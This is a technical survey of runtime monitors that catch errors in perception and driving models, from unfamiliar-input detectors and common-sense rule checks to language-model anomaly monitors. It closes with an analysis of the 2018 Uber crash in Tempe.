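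Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs can stop only a small share of errors when such inputs are rare. On the figures above, 10,000 ordinary photographs produce 630 errors, and 10,000 photographs brightened by a factor of 3 produce 4,480. The detector rejects all the brightened ones, which stops 4,480 of the 5,110 errors, or 88%, but also discards 5,520 correct answers. A working camera rarely spends half its time in strange conditions, however. If only 100 brightened photographs arrive alongside the 10,000 ordinary ones, the same detector stops 45 of 675 errors, or 7%.

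Guérin and colleagues simulated such a detector on 54 combinations of network and unfamiliar data. It did best when the unfamiliar images showed classes the model had not been trained to recognize, since the model is then bound to be wrong. Even there, it missed more than 7% of the errors in the median case, because the model also made mistakes on ordinary images. It did worse on images that the researchers had blurred, brightened, pixelated or deliberately altered to cause errors.

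They conclude that researchers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches. For the same reason, they left misclassified training images out when drawing boxes, as Henzinger's team had done. This raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while precision stayed at about 68%. The gain is small, but the change takes almost no extra work.

Li and colleagues argue that checks on a model's features or confidence do not properly measure whether an input is unfamiliar. A network trained to separate aeroplanes, cats and trucks does not need to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so its internal values for dogs overlap with those for cats. When they applied a standard distance measure to those values to pick out dogs as unfamiliar, it scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

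This supports the distinction Dario and colleagues make. They count every check that uses a model's internal values or outputs, including boxes, as a check for error, and they measure familiarity on the input alone.

The main argument for familiarity checks is that they need no knowledge of the model's errors. Nobody can compute a model's scope at run time, because that would require the right answer for every input. The four image statistics need only the training images. Engineers who retrain the model on the same data can keep these statistics but must redraw the boxes.

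Checking images independently of the model has another advantage, because a damaged image can distort the internal values that a box monitor relies on. In the runway experiment, the image statistics caught far more of the model's errors than the boxes did on most kinds of corrupted image, though they also rejected many images that the model had handled correctly. Three of the researchers who co-wrote the 2022 critique also worked on this experiment, and they now recommend using both kinds of check in sequence.

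That seems right, and it is compatible with the critique, since one can count the errors an image check catches as easily as those any other monitor catches. But judging by the 7% figure, an image check can do little when disturbances are rare. Most errors then occur on ordinary-looking images, where only a check on the model or its output might catch them.

### Performance by situation

Another approach is to estimate how often the model fails in conditions like the present ones. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the design domain into situations, such as "rainy, night", and keep a separate record for each. After *r* successes and *m* failures in a situation, the estimated success rate is

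(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *m* + 2)

so a situation without any evidence starts at 50%. The method also reports an uncertainty of 2 / (*r* + *m* + 2), which starts at 1 and shrinks as evidence builds up.

They tested the method with a detector on the 10,000 validation images of a public driving dataset, counting each person in an image as one trial.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
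|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The pooled figure is accurate for a clear day but badly wrong for fog at dawn or dusk. With only 22 people in that row, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 44%, still well below 65%. If many of the 22 appear in the same few images, they are not independent, and the range should be wider.

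If a car's sensors put the chance of fog at 80% and of clear weather at 20%, CUBICS adds 0.8 of a failure to the fog record and 0.2 to the clear-weather record. Persistent mistakes about the weather do more harm than this kind of uncertainty. When Herd and colleagues deliberately filed some clear-day results under fog, the estimate for fog rose visibly even when they misfiled only a small amount, because there was little genuine fog data to outweigh the misfiled results.

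The estimate is a reason to keep the car off the road in fog at dawn, or to collect more data in those conditions first, but it doesn't indicate whether the model is wrong about a particular image. The number of situations also grows quickly with the number of conditions. Eight conditions with four values each make 65,536 situations, and most would have no data. Old results never expire, so the record can go out of date as the model's performance drifts.

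The largest practical obstacle is probably finding the failures to count. In the test, human labels identified them. A car on the road has no record of a pedestrian it failed to detect unless another sensor or a later review supplies one. The lender has the same problem when outcomes are late or missing.

### Risk over a sequence of observations

All the methods so far judge one input at a time or keep a running tally, but danger often develops over several observations. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an aircraft about to land while vehicles move near the runway. The monitor has only noisy sensor readings of the vehicles' positions.

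A hidden Markov model represents this situation with a set of true states, the probability of moving from one state to another, and the probability of each observation in each state. The monitor uses a sequence of observations to calculate how likely each true state is, then uses those probabilities to calculate the risk of a collision within a set number of steps.

The probabilities of moving between states come from simulated runs, and some moves are too rare to estimate well. Skurka and colleagues therefore store a range for each probability. Both ends of the range start near the extremes and close in as data arrive:

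new bound = (*w* × old bound + *k*) / (*w* + *N*)

Here *N* is the number of times the runs passed through the starting state, *k* is the number of times this move followed, and *w* is the weight of the old bound. Suppose a van waiting beside the runway drove onto it in 9 of 90 simulated cases. With starting bounds of 1% and 99% and a weight of 10, the range becomes 9% to 19%.

Now a camera reports that the van is driving on. Suppose it reports this 80% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is not. If *p* is the chance of the move before the report, Bayes' rule puts the chance after it at

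0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*))

An ordinary Markov model uses the observed frequency, *p* = 10%, and calculates a risk of 47%. The cautious monitor uses the value in the range that gives the highest risk, here 19%, and calculates a risk of 65%. If the alarm threshold is 50%, only the cautious monitor raises an alarm. To avoid unnecessary caution, the method runs more simulations around sequences whose lowest and highest possible risks are still far apart.

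The researchers compared each monitor with an ideal one that uses the true probabilities. In a simulation of two robots trying not to collide, the ordinary Markov monitor underestimated the risk for almost half of the sequences, usually by a little, while the cautious monitor almost never did. Across the smaller benchmarks, the cautious monitor's false alarm rate stayed close to the ideal monitor's. It missed no more dangers than the ideal monitor, except in a version of snakes and ladders from which the researchers had withheld part of the state. Two monitors that learned directly from data, without a model of the system, were less accurate. One of them used conformal prediction and was meant for systems without random behaviour, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to it.

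The cautious monitor was slower than the ordinary Markov monitor, but it is probably still fast enough for many uses. On a benchmark with 2,161 states, it took 20 milliseconds per risk estimate, compared with 1.8 for the ordinary one. The number of states is a more serious limit. With 10,760 states, every method's estimates were far from the ideal, and on a benchmark with 21,520 states, the experiment did not finish within twelve hours. A busy street has far more states than that, and an engineer must decide in advance which features of the street the states should include.

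## Checking outputs against rules and common knowledge

Suppose a vision model outputs "a mailbox is crossing the street." A person can reject this without seeing the image or knowing how the model works, because mailboxes don't move by themselves. A reasonableness monitor automates this check by comparing a subsystem's output with rules and common knowledge, and it generates an explanation of the result. It doesn't require the training data or the model's internal values, so engineers can use it with proprietary models they can't inspect.

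### From a sentence to a verdict

Gilpin built such a monitor for one-sentence descriptions of scenes. It works in five steps:

1. Parse the sentence. A program labels each word with its part of speech and picks out the actor, the verb, the object and any added phrase, such as "in a storm".
2. Find the primitive act. Roger Schank's theory of language reduces physical actions to a few basic acts, such as INGEST (eat or drink), PROPEL (apply a force) and MOVE. The monitor looks up the verb in ConceptNet, a public database of common knowledge, and follows its "is a" links to the nearest of several words that Gilpin chose to represent the acts. "Grab", for example, represents GRASP.
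3. Classify the actor and the object. Links in the same database connect each noun to a broad class, such as person, animal or vehicle.
4. Test the constraints. Each act accepts only certain classes in each role.
5. Report the verdict, "reasonable" or "unreasonable", with the facts and the constraint behind it.

These are some of the constraints:

| Class | Can be the actor in | Can be the object of |
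|---|---|---|
| Person | INGEST, EXPEL, GRASP, MOVE, PROPEL | GRASP, MOVE, PROPEL |
| Animal | INGEST, EXPEL, GRASP, MOVE, PROPEL | INGEST, GRASP, MOVE, PROPEL |
| Object | GRASP | INGEST, GRASP, MOVE, PROPEL |
| Weather | PROPEL | None |

For "a mailbox crosses the street", the links lead from "cross" to MOVE and from "mailbox" to object. The description is unreasonable because an object cannot be the actor in MOVE, so a mailbox cannot move on its own.

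If the description also includes "in a hurricane", the parser stores the phrase as context. The monitor finds "hurricane" on a short hand-written list of extreme conditions, along with earthquakes, tornadoes and floods. Because an outside force can push a mailbox, the monitor changes the act from MOVE to PROPEL, with the mailbox as the thing pushed. The constraints allow this, so the monitor now labels the description reasonable. The list omits landslides, which could also carry a mailbox across a street.

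A second version of the monitor checks a car's planned actions against traffic rules. Gilpin wrote a script that searched the Massachusetts driver's manual for sentences containing words such as "if" and "because". The script produced 221 candidate rules, and she kept 90. If the car plans to move while a pedestrian is in the road, the monitor rejects the plan and gives the pedestrian as the reason.

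### Sound reasoning from bad facts

Gilpin tested the first version on 100 descriptions she had written. It accepted 8 of the 50 unreasonable descriptions and rejected 10 of the 50 reasonable ones. Gaps and mistakes in ConceptNet caused 14 of these 18 errors, and the parser caused the other 4.

The monitor accepted the description "a hamburger crossing the street", with the explanation that a hamburger is an animal that can move on its own. It had combined two links in ConceptNet, one from hamburger to food and another from food to animal. The conclusion follows from these links, so checking the logic would not have found the mistake. The explanation at least lets a reader see the false premise, which a verdict of "reasonable" alone would not.

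The second version judged all 24 of its test cases correctly. The cases were every combination of four traffic light states, three car movements, and the presence or absence of a pedestrian. The rules covered the same few conditions, so the test mainly confirmed that the software applied the rules.

Neither test used the output of a real vision model. Gilpin points out that a wrong image caption often describes a reasonable scene that isn't the one in the picture. If a model mistakes a child in the road for a dog, the caption "a dog crosses the street" satisfies every constraint. For a car, this is probably a more serious weakness than the hamburger case.

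Attempts to write down general common sense have a poor record. The *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018) describes Cyc, a 35-year effort to encode it in logic, which covered a great deal of knowledge but never became generally useful. The paper attributes this mainly to the brittleness of symbolic logic. It adds that knowledge collected from the public, as in ConceptNet, had also fallen short.

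Narrower rules have lasted better. *AUTO-DISCERN* (2021) gives the example of a 35 speed sign that looks like 85, where knowing that the car is in a city is enough to doubt the higher number. *Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2025) checks a vision model's label for a traffic light against the behaviour of nearby cars, since cars should be standing still at a red light. The gain depends strongly on how many images the rules apply to, and the traffic light rule can't be used when there are no other cars nearby.

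### Model assertions

An engineer who has seen a model make the same mistake several times can write a check for that mistake. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) calls such a check a model assertion, a short function that takes the model's recent inputs and outputs and returns a score, which is zero if it finds nothing wrong.

The main example is flicker, where a detector detects a car in one video frame, misses it in the next and detects it again in the one after. Real cars don't vanish and return that quickly, so at least one of the outputs is probably wrong. The assertion fires if an object appears, disappears and reappears within a set time. Another assertion fires when three vehicles overlap heavily in the image, and a third when the LiDAR model detects a vehicle where the camera model does not. For a model that classifies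 heart rhythms, the assertion fires if the diagnosis changes and changes back within 30 seconds.

These checks need far less knowledge than Gilpin's monitor. The flicker assertion assumes only that a car stays in view for a while, and uses no facts about what a car is or can do. Fewer of its assumptions can therefore be wrong, but it covers only the mistake its author had in mind, whereas Gilpin's monitor can check a sentence that nobody anticipated.

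Each of the six assertions that Kang and colleagues tested took at most 60 lines of code. They checked 50 random alarms from each assertion and found that 88% to 100% were real model errors. The detector had made some of these errors with high confidence, around the 94th percentile of all its detections, so a confidence threshold would have missed them.

The experiment did not measure how many errors the assertions missed. If a detector misses a pedestrian in every frame, its output is consistent, so checking for flicker cannot reveal the error. The check also needs frequent images, so Kang and colleagues could not use it on a driving dataset with only two images per second.

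An assertion can sometimes suggest a correction as well. If a detector misses a car in one frame, the car's position there should lie between its positions in the frames before and after. Retraining a detector on such corrections, without any new human labels, raised its accuracy score on a street video from 34.4 to 49.9 out of 100.

### Language models in place of the database

Some failures don't involve a wrong label. Tesla cars have reacted to unlit traffic lights on the back of a truck and braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. The detector was arguably right about the traffic lights, since they were real. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) calls these cases semantic anomalies, meaning familiar objects in a combination that misleads the system.

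Their monitor replaces ConceptNet and the table of constraints with a language model. Twice a second, an object detector turns the camera image into a list of objects and their surroundings, such as "traffic light on a truck". A program puts this list into a prompt for the language model, with instructions to check the objects step by step for any that could cause unsafe behaviour.

In a driving simulator, the language model monitor caught 92% of 50 anomalies, compared with 30% for a measure of the object detector's uncertainty and 48% for a measure of how unfamiliar the image looked. But the monitor also raised false alarms on 22% of normal observations, or about one every 2.3 seconds at two checks a second. The scoring was lenient, since an anomaly counted as caught if the monitor flagged it at any moment while it was in view.

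Many of the monitor's errors came from the object detector, which sometimes described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. As with the hamburger, the monitor's reasoning was mostly good, but it was working from incorrect descriptions. When the researchers supplied correct ones from the simulator, the monitor caught every anomaly and its false alarm rate fell to 8%.

The language model caught only 9% of the object detector's own mistakes and raised false alarms on 42% of correct detections, while the uncertainty measure caught 80% of the mistakes at a similar false alarm rate. This makes sense because a list of objects with one missing usually still describes an ordinary street. The two kinds of monitor therefore complement each other.

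A second experiment used a robot arm that puts blocks into bowls. The language model flagged 86% of the objects that looked confusingly like a block or a bowl, and only 16% of those that did not. But the arm failed about 30% of the time even with no extra object on the table, often for no clear reason, and common sense cannot predict those failures.

### A fast check and a slow one

Language models can take a long time to answer. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4, queried over a network, took an average of 18.9 seconds to reason step by step. A car at 50 km/h travels about 260 metres in that time.

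They therefore divide the work between two models. The fast one turns a description of the scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The monitor compares the new embedding *e* with stored embeddings *e*ᵢ from normal operation. In the simplest version, the anomaly score is

score = −max over *i* of (*e*ᵢ · *e*) / (|*e*ᵢ| |*e*|)

A score near −1 means the robot has encountered something almost identical before. The researchers set the threshold so that 95% of the normal observations pass when each is compared with the others. This check took about 0.03 seconds with a small model and 0.32 seconds with a larger one.

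Only observations that fail the fast check go to the slow model, which determines whether the anomaly is dangerous. In a test with a real drone, the drone landed as planned despite an unfamiliar but harmless keyboard on the ground, and went elsewhere when another drone was already on the landing spot. On written scenarios for an air taxi, GPT-4 recognized 89% of the dangerous anomalies and raised false alarms on 10% of the harmless ones.

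While the drone waits for the language model's answer, it follows a path from which it can still reach every emergency landing site. In 500 simulated scenarios, it always reached the site the model chose, while a planner that ignored the delay did so 23% of the time. But the researchers assumed in the simulation that the answer would take at most 1.5 seconds, far less than they measured for GPT-4.

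Like other familiarity checks, the fast check can mistake something ordinary but new, such as a street the car has never driven down, for an anomaly. In simulated driving, a version that made embeddings directly from images caught 86% of anomalies with 5% false alarms. When the stored images came only from routes without anomalies, its false alarm rate on the other routes rose to 57%.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

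*Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues, 2025) tests vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on photographs of real roads. The simplest method asks a model whether the scene is anomalous, yes or no. A longer method first asks the model to describe the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects, and the weather and light, then asks for a verdict based on the image and the descriptions. The researchers also used the longer method to label thousands of images, had people correct many of the labels, and trained a small model on the result.

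A car can behave correctly in an unusual scene, so *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) compares what the car did with what the scene required. A vision-language model takes a clip that ends before the outcome and outputs "continue", "slow", "stop" or "wait". A fixed rule then compares this output with the car's actual movement. If the model identifies a stop sign as a picture on a billboard and outputs "continue", but the car stops, the monitor reports an anomaly.

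The tests differ too much for a strict ranking, but the table shows the range of results.

| Monitor | Test material | Anomalies caught | False alarms | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues, larger text-embedding model | Simulated driving, correct descriptions | 95% | 5% | 0.32 s |
| Brusnicki and colleagues, one question to GPT-5 | Real photographs | 77% | 11% | 28.7 s |
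| Brusnicki and colleagues, five questions to Gemini 2.0 Flash | Real photographs | 90% | 14% | 17.8 s |
| Brusnicki and colleagues, small trained model | Real photographs | 91% | 3% | 0.08 s |
| Adejumo and colleagues, expected and actual movement | Generated video | 77% | 12% | 46.9 s (median) |

The small trained model looks best because it is accurate and fast enough for a moving car. However, half of its test images were anomalous. If only ten images in 10,000 were anomalous, it would catch about nine of them and raise about 320 false alarms.

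The small model's test images also came from the same collection as its training images. When Adejumo and colleagues trained their own model, it was right 94% of the time on variants of the scenes it had learned from, but only about 74% of the time on groups of scenes it had not seen in training. The small model's accuracy on a new kind of anomaly could therefore be well below its test score.

Most of the action monitor's errors came from its first step. Once the model had chosen an acceptable action, the comparison was right in 180 of 181 cases. When people marked the moment of decision by hand, the monitor caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a billboard, but only 19 of 40 cases in which the car ignored a real hazard, such as a fire hose lying across the lane. Ignoring a real hazard is often the more dangerous mistake. Each check takes 47 seconds, so the monitor is only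 useful for reviewing a drive afterwards.

### Judging and checking robots

Robot developers also use vision-language models to judge whether a robot has completed its task. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of these judges on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so guessing gives 0.5.

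The judges did well when they only had to identify which object had moved. On assembly tasks, where a part may stop just short of its socket, none scored above 0.60. When the evidence was unclear, they tended to report success, which can make a monitor miss failures. Longer reasoning did not fix this, but cropping the video to the relevant part raised the best model's score by 2.3 points.

Models trained specifically to detect robot failures scored lower than every general-purpose model except the smallest. Navasardyan and colleagues could compare five of these specialized models with their base models, and all five performed worse. This is another reason for caution about the small driving model, although robot arms and street scenes differ enough that the result may not carry over.

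A smaller learned detector can avoid the delay. *RC-NF* (2026) learns how a robot and the objects around it move during successful runs, then flags movements that would be improbable in such runs. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), RC-NF responds in under a tenth of a second. However, it outputs only a score, without a reason that a person could check.

Another solution is to have the language model write the check instead of performing it. *Code-as-Monitor* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot carrying bread in a pan. Before the robot starts, a vision-language model lists the conditions that must hold, such as that the bread stays in the pan and the pan stays level. Other software marks and tracks points on the pan and the bread. The model then writes a short program, in effect a model assertion, that calculates the pan's tilt from these points and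 reports a failure, with the reason, if the tilt exceeds 15 degrees. The program runs continuously without calling the model again until the next stage of the task.

Zhou and colleagues compared checks written as code with a system that repeatedly asked a vision-language model whether anything had gone wrong. When a simulated robot had to sweep half of a pile of blocks into an area, it succeeded 75% of the time with the coded checks and 17% with repeated questions, because code counts more reliably than the model. When it had to pour tea while the researchers disturbed the pot, it succeeded in 30% to 40% of runs with the coded checks and in none with repeated questions, because the model could not judge the pot's tilt from a single image.

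The written checks still depend on what the cameras capture. With one camera view instead of several, the success rate on a book-shelving task fell from 65% to 40%, partly because other objects hid the points the program needed. The program also tests only the conditions the model listed at the start of the stage, so the robot continues if a cat jumps onto the stove without touching the pan.

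## Settling disagreements between subsystems

Once every subsystem has a monitor, the monitors can disagree. A car's vision monitor may reject a label while its LiDAR monitor accepts an object in the same place, and the car still has to brake or keep driving. A fixed rule such as "always trust the LiDAR" settles this quickly but fails whenever the LiDAR is wrong. A vote works only if the subsystems estimate the same thing, and in a car they often don't. One identifies an object, another measures its distance, and another tracks the car's own movement.

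Anomaly Detection through Explanations (ADE), the architecture in Gilpin's thesis, settles disagreements by comparing the subsystems' reasons. Each monitor passes its verdict and the facts behind it to an explanation synthesizer, which tests those facts against a ranked list of goals to determine which subsystem to rely on or discount.

### Committees and a shared language

Gilpin modelled ADE on human organisations. She defines a committee as a group of subsystems that work on one task in a shared language. A car's brakes, steering and power control form one, because they all control its movement and exchange messages in the same format. In a good human committee, members see one another's work, so they can correct a colleague's mistakes or expel a colleague who keeps making them. People who sit on two committees carry information between them. A supervisor sets the goals, and members who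 think the supervisor is at fault can complain to a higher committee. Gilpin concedes that this arrangement is less efficient than giving each task to one person, but argues that a single bad member can do less damage.

*System-wide Monitoring Architectures with Explanations* proposes overlapping committees of subsystems but demonstrates a much simpler version. The demonstration has a vision subsystem, a LiDAR subsystem and a "tactics" subsystem, which covers the brakes, steering and power control. Each has its own monitor, and all the monitors send their results to one synthesizer. No subsystem belongs to two committees or queries another directly. If the synthesizer is faulty, an engineer has to add, remove or reorder its priorities. The experiments therefore test the synthesizer, but not whether committees would correct their own members.

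A vision model outputs labels such as "bicycle", a LiDAR outputs a cloud of points, and the car's controls output a log of numbers. ADE turns the outputs of all three subsystems into rough descriptions. It uses the vision labels as they are. For the LiDAR, a program finds the edges of objects in the points and describes their size, position and movement. Another program summarizes the control log in phrases such as "moving fast". Each description then becomes one or more triples, such as (object 4, size, large).

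A monitor checks these triples against rules, much as Gilpin's reasonableness monitor checks a sentence. Each subsystem has its own rules. For example, the tactics subsystem has a rule that a car travelling at high speed should not stop suddenly.

A verdict of "unreasonable" lowers the weight of a subsystem's output, but not to zero. If a vision model keeps changing its label for an object, the labels are poor evidence of what the object is, but the model has still detected something in that spot each time. The synthesizer can use the detection and discount the labels.

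One drawback of the shared language is that the triples in Gilpin's examples carry no probabilities. An object that the LiDAR barely detected can produce the same triple as one it measured clearly, and the synthesizer can't distinguish the two.

### The goal tree

The synthesizer ranks four priorities: the passenger's safety, the passenger's sense of safety, the passenger's comfort, and efficiency, such as a shorter route. Gilpin implemented only the first. It rests on two rules about successive moments *s* and *t*. The first defines a threat:

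*x* is a threat at *s* if and only if *x* is moving, near the car and large at *s*

The second defines when the passenger is safe:

the passenger is safe if velocity(*s*) = velocity(*t*) and no object is a threat at *s* or *t*

Velocity here is a rough description, such as "fast and straight ahead", so a small change in speed does not break the rule.

To apply the rules, the synthesizer works backwards. It starts from the goal, "the passenger is safe", and finds a rule that ends with it. It replaces the goal with that rule's conditions, then expands each condition in the same way until it reaches facts that it can look up in the monitors' triples. The result is a goal tree:

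- The car has velocity *V* at *s* and still has it at *t*.
- Every object at *s* is either not moving, not near or not large.
- Every object at *t* is either not moving, not near or not large.

When monitors conflict, the synthesizer builds an argument tree of the reasons it must test for each priority. An engineer can add or withdraw a reason and see whether the conclusion changes. For example, LiDAR is unreliable in fog, so a report of fog from a weather sensor weakens the reasons that rely on LiDAR. In the same way, the engineer can answer counterfactual questions, such as whether the car would have braked if the object had been smaller.

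### The Uber crash in simulation

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat. Two months later, Fortune (2018) reported the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause.

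Gilpin worked from the NTSB's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*. According to the report, as the thesis quotes it, radar and LiDAR registered Herzberg about six seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph. The software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. It did not determine that the car needed emergency braking until 1.3 seconds before impact.

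Gilpin and her colleagues rebuilt the scene in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The table shows the source of each input and the result from its monitor.

| Subsystem | Source of the input | Description | Monitor's verdict | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | Labels set by hand | The label alternates between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Unreasonable | Discount this output |
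| LiDAR | Simulated points, with noise added by hand | A large object is moving | Reasonable | Avoid the object |
| Tactics | Simulated drive based on the preliminary findings | The car has moved fast and straight for ten seconds | Reasonable | Proceed |

The simulator could not show a pedestrian wheeling a bicycle, so Gilpin added noise to the LiDAR data to make the detected object as long as a pedestrian with a bicycle.

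Each subsystem recommends something different, so a vote would not have helped. The synthesizer instead goes through the goal tree. The object the LiDAR detected is moving, near and large, so none of the exceptions applies and the synthesizer adds a triple that labels the object a threat. A threat violates the passenger-safety goal, so the synthesizer accepts the LiDAR detection, discounts the vision labels and overrules the plan to proceed. Its explanation recommends that the car veer and slow down, because the car is travelling too fast to stop suddenly. The rules in the thesis account for the threat and the warning against a sudden stop, but not for the choice to veer.

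Gilpin describes counterfactual queries but does not work one through for the crash. Her rules make it easy to do so:

- If the object had been small, the exception "not large" would have applied, and the synthesizer would have found no threat.
- If the vision label had been a steady "bicycle", the threat would have remained, because it rests on the LiDAR's facts alone.
- If the LiDAR had failed, only the vision system's detection would have remained, with no size or movement attached. The rules could not have established a threat, and the car would have continued.

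The last answer is the most useful to an engineer, because it reveals that the whole decision depends on one sensor.

In the demonstration, the rules lead to the intended conclusion when given the intended facts. This doesn't show that a real vision system and LiDAR would have supplied those facts, and the vision system and LiDAR in Tempe did not.

### What the final investigation found

Gilpin's thesis attributes the changing labels to the camera's vision system. But the NTSB's final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), attributes the first label to radar and all the later ones to LiDAR. The NTSB adopted the report nine months before Gilpin finished her thesis. In the recording from the car's forward camera, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact.

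| Seconds before impact | Sensor | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | LiDAR | Unknown object | Stays still |
| 4.2 | LiDAR | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | LiDAR | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | LiDAR | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between staying still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | LiDAR | Bicycle | Stays still |
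| 2.5 | LiDAR | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | LiDAR | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | LiDAR | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The wrong labels did so much damage because the software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a "goal" that it assigned to each kind of object. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the past positions. That left it with only one position, which isn't enough to calculate a speed, so it usually predicted that the object would stay still. If the label lasted until the next measurement, the software assigned the usual goal of a vehicle or bicycle, which is to travel along its lane. It never predicted that Herzberg would keep moving sideways into the car's path.

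Even with a correct label, the software might not have predicted that the pedestrian would cross the road, because it didn't assign a crossing goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted the crossing from her speed, but only if it had classified her as a pedestrian continuously.

Uber's software settled disagreements between sensors by ranking the sensors and giving more weight to recent detections. But ranking sensors doesn't help when the preferred sensor keeps giving inconsistent readings. Gilpin ranks goals instead, so the sensor that prevails can change from one disagreement to the next.

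With the real data, ADE would have inherited the fault if its LiDAR descriptions had come from Uber's own tracking software. Each time the label changed, the software treated the object as still, so ADE would have applied the exception "not moving" and found no threat. When the label lasted, the software treated the object as moving again, so ADE's verdict would have switched back and forth with the labels.

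ADE would have had a better chance if its monitor had worked directly from the LiDAR points and kept its own record of positions, regardless of label. Gilpin's demonstration does process the points separately. The synthesizer could then have discounted the real LiDAR's labels and kept its detection, as it did with the simulated camera. The final report is consistent with the principle, but not with the thesis's division of roles between an unreliable camera and a reliable LiDAR.

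### Why the car braked too late

According to the preliminary findings, Uber's system did not use emergency braking under computer control and was not designed to alert the operator. According to the final report, however, the software could brake at up to 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) if this would prevent a collision. When it detected an emergency that required harder or more abrupt braking than its limits allowed, it first withheld all braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was concerned about false alarms. During that second, the software could recheck the hazard and the operator could take over.

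If maximum permitted braking could not prevent the collision after the one-second delay, the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown instead of braking hard to lessen the impact. In Tempe, the delay began 1.2 seconds before impact, so the alert came with 0.2 seconds left.

The software also limited the increase in braking to 5 m/s³. At that rate, a car travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) takes 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted braking and covers 25.7 metres in that time. It then needs another 16.3 metres to stop, for a total of 42 metres. At its original speed, the car would cover that distance in 2.1 seconds, so even without the one-second delay, a warning 1.2 seconds before impact came too late for it to stop within the software's limits.

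For ADE, much would have depended on the distance meant by "near", which Gilpin's rule does not specify. If it means within 50 metres, the rule can identify a threat 2.5 seconds before impact, just in time for a full stop. If it means within 30 metres, the rule leaves only 1.5 seconds. Gilpin analysed the simulated log afterwards, so her test does not show when a warning would have reached the brakes.

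Slowing the car without stopping it might have been enough to avoid hitting Herzberg. The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking system, which Uber's software switched off whenever it took control. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming perfect sensors. Its system began to brake 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided her in 17 of the simulations, because slowing the car gave her time to get past. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph.

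Volvo and Uber avoided conflicts between the two systems by turning one of them off. They gave two reasons for not running both at once. The systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brake module could not prioritize between commands if both systems sent them.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes and to brake as hard as the software's limits allow, even when braking can't prevent a collision. It also made Volvo's system available during automated driving. These repairs don't require a synthesizer. The case for ADE is that engineers can't foresee every such fault, so they need a monitor that can catch the ones nobody has listed.

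Gilpin calls failed communication between subsystems the root cause of the crash. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. The accounts differ partly because the NTSB was also judging why people had relied so heavily on unfinished software. As for the software itself, the record fits Gilpin's broader concern well, since it contains no report of any sensor or system failure during the trip.

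### A test with inserted errors

Gilpin also tested ADE on nuScenes, a public collection of labelled driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. The smaller version she used contains 18,538 labelled objects. Its labels are carefully checked, so she added errors herself. For each frame, a program picked about half of the objects at random and either replaced the object's label or changed its size by up to two standard deviations. She ran the test ten times and averaged the results.

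Gilpin compared three settings. The first has no synthesizer, so ADE reports every error that any subsystem's monitor finds. In the second, ADE always prefers one arbitrarily chosen subsystem, and in the third it uses the passenger-safety priority. Gilpin gives false alarms and misses as shares of all objects. About half of the objects were scrambled, so doubling these figures gives roughly the share of intact objects that ADE wrongly flagged and the share of scrambled objects that it missed.

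| Setting | Correct | False alarms, share of all objects | Misses, share of all objects | False alarms among intact objects | Misses among scrambled objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No synthesizer | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% | 14.2% | 14.6% |
| One subsystem always preferred | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% | 15.8% | 6.4% |
| Safety priority | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 9.6% | 3.4% |

With the safety priority, ADE missed about 315 of roughly 9,270 scrambled objects, compared with about 1,350 without a synthesizer. This improvement is hard to explain.

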